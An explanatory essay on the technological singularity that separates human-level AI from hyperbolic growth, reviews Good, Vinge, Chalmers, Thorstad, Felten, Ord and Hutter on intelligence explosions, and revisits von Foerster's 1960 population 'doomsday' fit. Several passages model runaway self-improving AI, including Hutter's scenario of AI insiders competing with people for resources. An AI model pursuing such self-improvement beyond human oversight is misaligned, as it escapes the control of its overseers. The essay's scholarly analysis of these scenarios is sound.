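# Human-level AI, the intelligence explosion and the claim that technological change will become vertical

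## Human-level AI and a vertical curve are two different claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which technology changes so fast that the past is no longer much of a guide to the future. Mathematicians, computer scientists and economists have argued about it since the 1950s, usually together with the idea that machines will one day match human intelligence. The two ideas are easy to confuse. In July 2026, public remarks by Elon Musk and by Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, put the word "singularity" back in the news. Fortune (2026) described the forecast that had helped to make the word popular. In a 2005 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would merge around 2045. Human-level AI could arrive on his schedule without the upheaval he expected sixteen years later.

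Human-level AI means a system that does most intellectual work about as well as people do. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Others call it strong AI, a phrase that has another meaning in philosophy.

### Four claims

Discussions of the singularity tend to run four claims together:

1. Machines reach human level.
2. AI then speeds up progress, because AI systems do some of the research, including research on AI.
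3. Technological change becomes far faster than ever before. This is the singularity in the loose sense, and nothing in it is infinite.
4. Some quantity, such as population, output or knowledge, goes to infinity at a definite date. This is the singularity in the strict sense. On a graph the curve has a vertical asymptote, an upright line that it approaches and never crosses.

None of these claims entails the next. Suppose people stay at 100 on some scale of ability while machines start at 60 and gain two points a year. The machines draw level after twenty years and then pull ahead, still gaining two points a year. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, calls this pattern a linear takeover. He notes that it could still come as a shock, because people are bad at telling apart different degrees of less-than-human ability and would notice little until the machines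 came close.

Whether a machine as able as a researcher speeds up progress depends on its price. A system that costs more to run than a researcher earns adds little research labor. Sandberg reports that Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of AI, treated the moment when machine intelligence becomes cheaper than human intelligence as a key step.

AI can also speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion, a run of rapid gains in machine intelligence that occurs because AI systems design better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good described such an explosion in 1965. Whether the run continues depends on how much each gain contributes to the next. If each improvement leads on average to another half its size, one initial step is followed by a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and the total never exceeds two steps. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) says an explosion requires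 an average above one, as in a chain of nuclear fissions that has gone critical. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates feedback through software from feedback through chip technology and chip production, and allows that the software loop may exist but be too weak to drive an explosion by itself.

An economy that doubled every month would grow faster than any in history, but its output would still be finite on every date. In Sandberg's summary, the economist Robin Hanson models past growth as a series of eras with steady growth rates, in which output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. A further era with a doubling time of a few weeks would be a singularity only in the loose sense.

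The strict claim can be made without AI. Several authors have fitted world population with the formula N = C/(T − t), which has no term for machines. C is a constant, t is the year and T is the year in which the formula gives infinity.

Many writers on AI safety now avoid the word "singularity" and instead use "takeoff" for the transition to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. A hard takeoff is quick and sudden, while a soft one is gradual. These terms don't match the four claims exactly either. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, notes that a hard takeoff need not involve self-improvement, since human engineers might make the decisive advance themselves. And the "slow takeoff" that the researcher Paul Christiano predicts results in hyperbolic growth, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

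### Two senses of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, divided AI into "weak" and "strong". Weak AI treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the thesis that a suitably programmed computer is a mind and literally understands things. Searle argued against strong AI by imagining a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and using an English rulebook to answer Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The man gets so good at this that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program understands no more than the man does.

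Searle's argument assumes from the start that the machine performs flawlessly. If he is right, machines may still answer questions, prove theorems and design chips as well as people do, but without understanding.

Futurists use the phrase "strong AI" to describe what a machine can do. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) names "nanotechnology and strong AI" as coming sources of wealth, and he clearly means what such systems could do. A claim about the speed of technology depends on what machines can do and at what cost, so it doesn't require an answer to Searle's question.

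### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. The first known use of the word for human history is in Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The wording is Ulam's, and his account of the conversation gives no formula or date and does not mention thinking machines.

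Later writers have read a lot into this sentence. Kurzweil quotes it as von Neumann's and takes it to mean that progress is exponential, which is more than "accelerating" implies. The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, also credits the words to von Neumann but thinks they strongly suggest an illusion.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge tied the word "singularity" to AI. He argued in a 1993 essay that progress will go much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that people cannot see past that point. Kurzweil then gave the word its widest audience, defining the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) told a critic that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, not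 a point of infinity. The event horizon is the boundary that hides the inside from an outside observer, where densities are large but finite. Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, uses the same image when he writes that humanity is already "past the event horizon".

Kurzweil (2005) does, however, invoke the mathematical sense in the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near*. He speculates that a civilisation able to colonise other universes could push its intelligence beyond any finite level, and he likens this to singularities in mathematical functions. The likeness is partial, because a strict singularity requires the quantity to pass every finite level before a fixed date. Plain exponential growth also passes every finite level, but only if it has unlimited time.

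By 2007 the word "singularity" had so many uses that Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, observes that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past understates how much change is coming. In its strong form, the school holds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

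Yudkowsky attributes the event-horizon school to Vinge. It holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will become stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, just as nobody can predict where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing as well as Deep Blue.

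Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours could design minds smarter still. Its strong claim is that this becomes a runaway feedback loop on the timescale of transistors rather than neurons, and produces superintelligence before it hits physical limits.

Yudkowsky argues that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might forecast the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, beyond the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. An event-horizon believer would have to answer that no such forecast is possible. An intelligence-explosion believer would have to answer that progress will be far ahead of the old curve by then. None of the schools needs anything to become infinite. Smooth exponentials stay finite, unpredictability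 is not a growth rate, and Yudkowsky's explosion ends at physical limits.

Sandberg's list is longer. He finds nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change: exponential or faster growth of technology, along with the economic and social change linked to it
- self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of the next technology
- intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop
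- emergence of superintelligence: the creation of minds smarter than human ones
- prediction horizon: a point past which present-day people cannot foresee events
- phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation, such as AI succeeding humanity
- complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability together, until a crisis
- inflexion point: the moment on an S-curve (growth that starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling) when acceleration gives way to slowing
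- infinite progress: the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in a finite time

Only infinite progress is a singularity in the strict sense, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. The inflexion point is nearly the opposite, since it marks the start of a slowdown. Yudkowsky objects to that usage because it defines the moment without giving any argument for why it should matter. Writers often hold several of the nine at once, as Sandberg says Vinge does.

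### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so fast that the quantity reaches infinity on a finite date, called the blow-up date. An invented quantity that is 1 in 2000 and 2 in 2020 could fit either pattern. The hyperbola in this table is 40 divided by the number of years left until 2040.

| Year | Hyperbola: 40/(2040 − year) | Exponential: doubles every 20 years |
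|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 2 | 2 |
| 2030 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 2035 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 2039 | 40 | 3.9 |
| 2040 | infinite | 4 |

The hyperbola doubles whenever the time left until 2040 halves. Starting in 2000, the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, then 2.5. Any number of these spans adds up to less than 40 years, so infinitely many doublings fit before 2040. The hyperbola reaches 40 in 2039, while the exponential doesn't reach it until about 2106.

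A single equation covers both cases. Sandberg discusses it as a model of the growth of knowledge:

X′ = g·X^φ

Here X is the quantity, X′ is the amount it gains per year, g is a constant, and the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly the yearly gain depends on the current size of X. With φ equal to 1, the yearly gain is a fixed share of X and growth is exponential; in the table that share is about 3.5% at every date. With φ above 1, the share rises as X grows, and X becomes infinite at a finite date. The hyperbola in the table has φ = 2 and g = 1/40, and its yearly growth rate is 2.5% in 2000, 20% in 2035 and 100% in 2039.

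An exponent only slightly above 1 is enough to give the curve a blow-up date, although that date may be a long way off. At φ = 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, so if the first takes 20 years, the whole infinite series takes just under 300. Growth can also be faster than exponential without having a blow-up date, if doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. This happens when successive doublings take 20/1, 20/2, 20/3, 20/4 years and so on.

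The hyperbola gives −40 for 2041. Nobody can believe such a formula all the way to its blow-up date. Some economists exclude exponents above 1 in advance because infinite knowledge in a finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is too quick. A formula can fit the past and the near future well, then fail close to its blow-up date because something it leaves out has begun to matter. Physicists treat singularities in theories of gravity the same way, as marking the limit of the theory's use. Sandberg would judge a growth model chiefly by its fit to ordinary years, and read its blow-up date as a sign that the pattern of growth must change around then or earlier. That seems right as far as it goes, and it means that the impossibility of infinite growth counts only against the strict claim, not against the expectation that AI will make technology move a hundred times faster.

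### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil's curves are mostly exponential. Some are double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Both kinds stay finite. In *The Six Epochs* he writes that before the middle of the century growth rates will be so steep that they "appear essentially vertical", but he adds that mathematically they will remain finite. He also writes that several trends are reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage when an exponential trend becomes noticeable, soon before it turns explosive. His illustration shows a line that runs almost flat, bends, and then rises steeply.

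That bend comes from how the graph is drawn. If the exponential in the table is plotted from 2000 to 2100, with a vertical axis that just fits its final value of 32, the line stays low for decades and reaches a quarter of the chart's height in 2060, so the knee seems to be around there. If the same curve is plotted to 2200, when it reaches 1,024, its value in 2060 is less than 1% of the chart's height, and the line does not reach a quarter of the height until 2160. The knee has moved by a century even though the growth is the same. On any chart of this kind, the curve reaches a quarter of its final height exactly two doublings before the right-hand edge.

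Modis makes the same objection, that what Kurzweil sees as a knee shifts towards the future as one enlarges the vertical scale. If the vertical scale is logarithmic, so that equal distances stand for equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000), and the years are evenly spaced along the bottom, an exponential is a straight line with no knee.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential on an ordinary chart looks vertical at whatever date the chart stops, so a person plotting progress in 1800 would have found a singularity due in 1800. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes Altman making a similar observation, that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards".

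Kelly's argument works against anyone who reads a date off the steep end of an exponential, but it doesn't apply to a hyperbola, which in the example blows up in 2040 whatever the chart's scale and wherever the chart stops. Kelly blurs the difference when he says that exponentials are straight on a log-log plot, a graph with both axes logarithmic. Power laws are straight on such a plot, but exponentials are not. The hyperbola is straight there only if the horizontal axis shows the years left until 2040, and drawing that axis requires choosing 2040 first.

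In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil granted that an exponential looks the same everywhere and argued instead from its consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and the effects on the world were far larger. On this reading, the knee is the level at which a technology begins to matter to most people. It is sensible to look for that level, but we can't find it from the shape of the curve. We need separate evidence about how many nodes, or how much computing power, it takes to transform a society, and Modis warns that any such threshold is subjective and carries large uncertainties.

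## I. J. Good's argument from a smarter machine to an explosion

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion is three sentences long. I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper mostly about how brains handle meaning and memory. He thought designers would have to understand the brain, or human thought, better than they did before they could build an ultraintelligent machine. Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building one early. The argument has four steps:

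1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

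It is hard to deny that machine design is intellectual work, but a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design something better than itself. Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing step in *The Singularity*. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than they are, so it can design a machine better than any that people can design, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor. A smaller problem remains, because Good compares the machine with any one person, whereas large teams design computers and build on decades of earlier work. A machine that outdoes every individual engineer might not outdo the industry, at least until there is enough hardware to run many copies of it.

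Even if the machines keep getting better, they might never get far, or might take centuries to do so. The outcome depends on how much each machine improves on its maker, whether those gains shrink, and how long each round takes.

If every machine is 10% better than its maker, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 rounds. That is about four years if a round takes a month, and 98 years if a round takes two years. If every machine is only 1% better, the same improvement takes 463 rounds.

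Shrinking gains make a bigger difference. If they halve each round, as in the earlier example, a first gain of 10% leads to a total gain of only about 21%. If each gain is instead 10% divided by the number of the round (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the total has no ceiling, but the machines need more than 600 rounds to become twice as good. The phrase "even better machines" accurately describes all these cases, but only some of them are explosions.

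Good's argument also starts from a machine far more intelligent than the cleverest person, so it does not explain how machines would get from human-level intelligence to ultraintelligence.

### Vinge's runaway and his window

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, put more weight on timing. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to speed up progress, and he saw no reason why that progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and us.

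The analogy makes a large acceleration easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that each round will be shorter than the last, because human imagination was one big speed-up and Vinge's argument requires a series of them.

He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window with about four years left. He based the dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous few decades, so getting them wrong would not weaken the runaway argument.

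Vinge thought the runaway could start with something other than AI. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely enough with computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems. But he thought something smarter than people had to take over the work. Otherwise, he expected only a glut of technical riches.

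He also described how the explosion might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. People would then be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and superhuman intelligence would never emerge. Good's loop would not start because machines could not take over machine design.

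### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

David Chalmers, a philosopher, wanted a version of the argument precise enough that an opponent would have to choose a premise to reject. He defines three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

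1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which he considers conservative. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

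He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should produce it faster. He admits that every path to AI had proved surprisingly hard.

Good left out the step from human-level AI to a smarter machine, which Chalmers supplies with his premise that AI will lead to AI+. He argues that people will probably build AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. A program that learns is extendible, since its makers can improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. Having babies also produces human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve the process to produce greater intelligence. Brain emulation has a similar limitation, because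 a perfect copy of a brain is no smarter than the original, but Chalmers expects it to help researchers find an extendible method.

The explosion is the move from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers bases this step on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, it can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. The thesis guarantees that the gains are large enough and don't shrink. It doesn't limit how long each round takes, so to conclude that AI++ will arrive "soon after" AI+, he separately assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our brains.

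Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one class of systems, and only for enough rounds to reach superintelligence. He also shows how to make the argument without the notion of intelligence, for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. For example, if better programmers can create proportionately better programmers, and people can create a system that programs better than they do, then programming ability will explode. Other abilities will explode with it only if they depend on programming ability in the right way. He finds this dependence more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

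A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers's examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He does not count everything that would prevent a singularity, because the argument would then conclude only that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it, which is close to trivial. A lack of energy or money is a borderline case, since one could equally say that the system never had the capacity. He notes that most feedback loops in nature stall for lack of resources, but expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

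Chalmers considers motives the most likely defeater. People may decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems may see that creating successors is not in their interests. Vinge thought it hopeless to rely on people holding back, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. When Chalmers put the question to cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed with Vinge's reasoning. I see no way to settle this from the argument itself, and Chalmers says the same about the motives of future systems.

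### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Most critics have questioned whether "general intelligence" means anything, or whether machines will reach human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants both points for the sake of argument and attacks the assumptions about growth behind the claim that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim needs very strong evidence, since even an intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold.

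One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. In the 2000s, the same amount yielded less than one. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves. He accepts that it may not matter much for small advances beyond current knowledge, but even a slow decline in productivity adds up over many rounds of improvement.

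Defenders answer that total progress depends on the number of researchers as well as on what each one achieves. Moore's law held throughout the eighteenfold decline in research productivity because companies kept adding labor and capital. Human researchers cannot increase their own numbers on demand, but AI systems that find ways to run more efficiently can, because more of them then fit on the same chips. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that growth can then be faster than exponential even in a model where ideas get harder to find, if the extra research labor outweighs the extra difficulty. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing research productivity. The dispute is therefore about the size of diminishing returns, since their existence alone does not refute Good.

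Chalmers gives little evidence on that. He observes that a small difference in design ability seems to lead to a large difference in what people design, as with Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it doesn't show what happens after many rounds. He also objects that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. I think both objections are right. As a fallback, Chalmers argues that a limited gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion, which is a weaker conclusion than AI++.

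Thorstad's next worry is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, and it is implausible that all of these will become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a serious objection to an explosion within days, but a weaker one to the loose singularity, because research that goes ten times faster would already be extraordinary. Some of the possible loops also don't depend on factories, such as two that Ord lists, in which an AI system makes the training of its successor more efficient or adjusts its own internal parameters. Ord agrees with Thorstad that no loop is likely to become arbitrarily short. In his models, this rules out the strict singularity but still allows growth faster than exponential.

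Thorstad also points to physical limits. The best chips have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics surely limits intelligence too, but replies that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the limit. Ord adds that growth can be explosive over many orders of magnitude before it reaches a limit. These replies address how far growth can go, but Thorstad also argues that it will be slowed, because even where engineers can find a way around an obstacle, the search takes time. Defenders of the explosion argument have less to say about this.

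Chalmers concludes that people should take the hypothesis very seriously, which is compatible with Thorstad's conclusion that they should not yet place much confidence in it. Thorstad also writes that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. That goes beyond his arguments, since they are meant to show that its advocates have not made their case.

### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

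Intelligence might also grow more slowly than the resources put into it. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this argument in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. He plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards and found that they had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, even though computing power had grown exponentially and chess algorithms had improved at a similar pace.

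Felten then asked what would follow if designing machines is like playing chess. If the yearly gain in a machine's intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of its present intelligence, its intelligence will grow only slightly faster than a straight line. There will be no explosion, even though each machine designs a better one. Felten thought such diminishing returns were very plausible for machine design, though he granted that nobody knows. He said this was enough to cast doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

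Thorstad makes a similar argument from a wider survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

The trouble is that chess programs get their marks on the Elo scale, and the shape of the line depends on the scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should take 64% of the points, whatever their absolute ratings. Ord points out that Elo is just the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A gain of 400 points multiplies strength by ten. Take a program that starts at 2000 and gains 50 points a year, which is roughly the historical rate Felten gives:

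| Year | Elo rating | Strength (year 0 = 1) | Expected score against the year 0 program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 2400 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | 2800 | 100 | 99% |
| 24 | 3200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same program, but its rating rises in a straight line, its strength rises exponentially, and its expected score levels off. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in chess is best described as linear or exponential.

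Some of Felten's readers had immediately raised this objection, and he answered them in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that the two scales make identical predictions, so the question is which measures skill more naturally. He chose Elo because chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's classes of player are spaced 200 Elo points apart. One reader, Sami Liedes, objected that we can only rank players from worse to better, so any number we attach to the ranks is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but said other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a program gets wrong.

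The choice of scale can even create a singularity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a chess program whose skill, I, climbs steadily towards perfect play, which counts as 1. If skill is instead measured as 1/(1 − I), it goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection. The new curve has a vertical asymptote, even though a very good chess program has become only slightly better. Chalmers had already noted that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore limits it to measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence, which helps only if our intuitions can tell a machine twice as intelligent from one ten times as intelligent.

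Ord's point means the straight line is not evidence, but part of Felten's argument still holds. Changing the scale does not change when each machine appeared or what resources it took to get there. At 50 Elo points a year, a program's strength grows by about 33% a year, while Felten puts the growth of computing power at about 60%. So output grew more slowly than input even on the scale that makes chess look exponential, and better algorithms were an additional input. If machine design behaves the same way, the proportionality thesis is false. But chess may be a poor guide to machine design, because chess has a best possible way to play. Felten cited research that put perfect play at a rating of around 3600, not far above the best programs of 2018, and he expected ratings to flatten within a few years. Nobody has shown that a comparable ceiling lies just above the abilities of today's machine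 designers.

### What insiders and outsiders would observe

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who mostly agrees with Chalmers, asks who could tell that an explosion was happening. He imagines a society of software minds, the insiders, running on ever faster computers while ordinary people watch from outside.

If the extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their virtual surroundings equally, the insiders notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. The outsiders can at first record events and replay them in slow motion, though they fall further behind as they do. Later they can measure only coarse statistical properties. An advanced society would have good reasons to compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so Hutter doubts that the outsiders would still connect what they see with intelligence. If the extra computing power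 instead goes into creating more minds, no individual becomes more intelligent, although the society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant.

These cases depend on the difference between speed and intelligence. Chalmers treats a speed explosion as a separate possibility. If AI researchers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and run on the computers they improve, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Their speed would then grow without limit within four years, without making them any smarter. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. Hutter allows that a faster mind can make better decisions by thinking longer about each observation, but suspects a limit to how much anyone can do with a given amount of information. In a world that consisted only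 of tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is easy to learn, more speed would not produce more intelligence.

Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. This is less of a problem for claims about technology than for claims about intelligence, because people can see inventions, output and factories even if they have no idea how intelligent the makers are. People also measure technological change by their own clocks. In one of Hutter's scenarios they could hardly miss it, because the insiders convert more and more matter into computers and the outsiders have to compete with them for resources.

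### A mechanism without a rate or a date

Good argued that if machines can design machines, better machines can mean faster improvement, and the objections don't rule this out. But his argument doesn't establish how fast progress would accelerate, because that depends on the size of the gains, how quickly they shrink and how long each round of improvement takes. Good, Vinge and Chalmers had no measurements of any of these. AI companies have only recently begun to publish figures on how much AI speeds up their research.

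Good's argument gives no date. Writers who accepted it got their dates elsewhere, often from hardware trends. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Yudkowsky, in a 1996 essay that he later marked as obsolete, expected a singularity by 2021. Vinge expected one by 2030, and Chalmers thought it could take centuries.

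## The population equation that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

Five years before Good published his argument, three researchers at the University of Illinois calculated when the human population would become infinite. In *Doomsday* (1960), Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates and arrived at late 2026, a date that has now passed. The curve has a singularity in the strict sense, a point at which its value becomes infinite. Von Foerster was a physicist who worked on cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things.

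### Why a larger population might grow faster

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off along an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and can form coalitions, until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may be better at removing hazards and improving living conditions, so growth might speed up as numbers rise.

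The authors defined a as the birth rate minus the death rate. They called it "productivity", though it has nothing to do with output per worker. They then assumed that it rises with the number of people, N:

a = a₀·N^(1/k)

The constants a₀ and k have to come from data. Since the population gains a·N people a year, its yearly gain is a₀·N^(1 + 1/k). This is the growth equation X′ = g·X^φ again, with φ equal to 1 + 1/k. For any positive k, φ is above 1 and the population has a blow-up date, t*:

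N = K/(t* − t)^k

Here t is the year, and K is a constant that depends on a₀ and k.

The authors found 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, after discarding those that seemed to copy one another. They then used least squares, a method that picks the constants with the smallest total of squared errors, and got:

- t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
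- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

They had tentatively called the dependence on N "weak", but with k so close to 1, the growth rate roughly doubles whenever the population doubles. The curve's typical error (the root-mean-square deviation) was about 7%. That is a close fit for a curve that rises from 95 million people in year 0 to 2.7 billion in 1958, especially as nobody counted the ancient populations.

The table compares the formula with UN estimates. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* gives the UN figure for 2024. The world population reached 8 billion in 2022. It had grown by one billion since 2010 and by two billion since 1998, according to a UN statement quoted in *Slavný vědec před 60 lety stanovil konec lidstva na rok 2026*, an article in the Czech magazine Dotyk.

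| Start of year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate for the year (billions) | Yearly growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 | 14% |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 | 34% |

The formula's result changes greatly within a single year as the date approaches November 2026. NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) reports that the formula gives 131 billion people for 2025. That is its result for the middle of the year, but it gives 96 billion for the start.

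The equation also gives absurd results when run backwards. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" calculates that a population of one, a hypothetical Adam, would have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### How a fit produced a Friday

The 0.87 in 2026.87 means that 87% of the year has passed. Because the figure is rounded to two decimals, it could refer to any date from 12 to 16 November. Von Foerster was born on 13 November 1911, and 13 November 2026 was a Friday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the choice of day was a joke.

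The paper's error bar runs from May 2021 to May 2032, or about 4,000 days. The calculation also leaves out the year 1958, according to a note in the paper, and including it could easily have moved the result by more than a few days. The eleven-year range is still too narrow, because it assumes that the formula is correct and stays correct. It covers scatter in the estimates but not changes in how many children people have.

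### What Charlemagne could have predicted

The authors claimed that Charlemagne, given their equation and the population evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have done so to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years. This sounds like a forecast that kept improving for over a millennium, but each observer also had less time left to predict. Taking a representative year for each:

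| Observer | Years left until 2026.87 | Claimed error (years) | Error as a share of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlemagne, 800 | 1,227 | 300 | 24% |
| Elizabeth I, 1600 | 427 | 110 | 26% |
| Napoleon, 1810 | 217 | 30 | 14% |
| The authors, 1960 | 67 | 10 | 15% |

Most of the improvement disappears. Someone who always misjudged the remaining time by a quarter would get closer to the date every century without learning anything. The comparison also assumes that every observer already had the right equation, and it measures their accuracy against the paper's own date because there was no actual event to predict.

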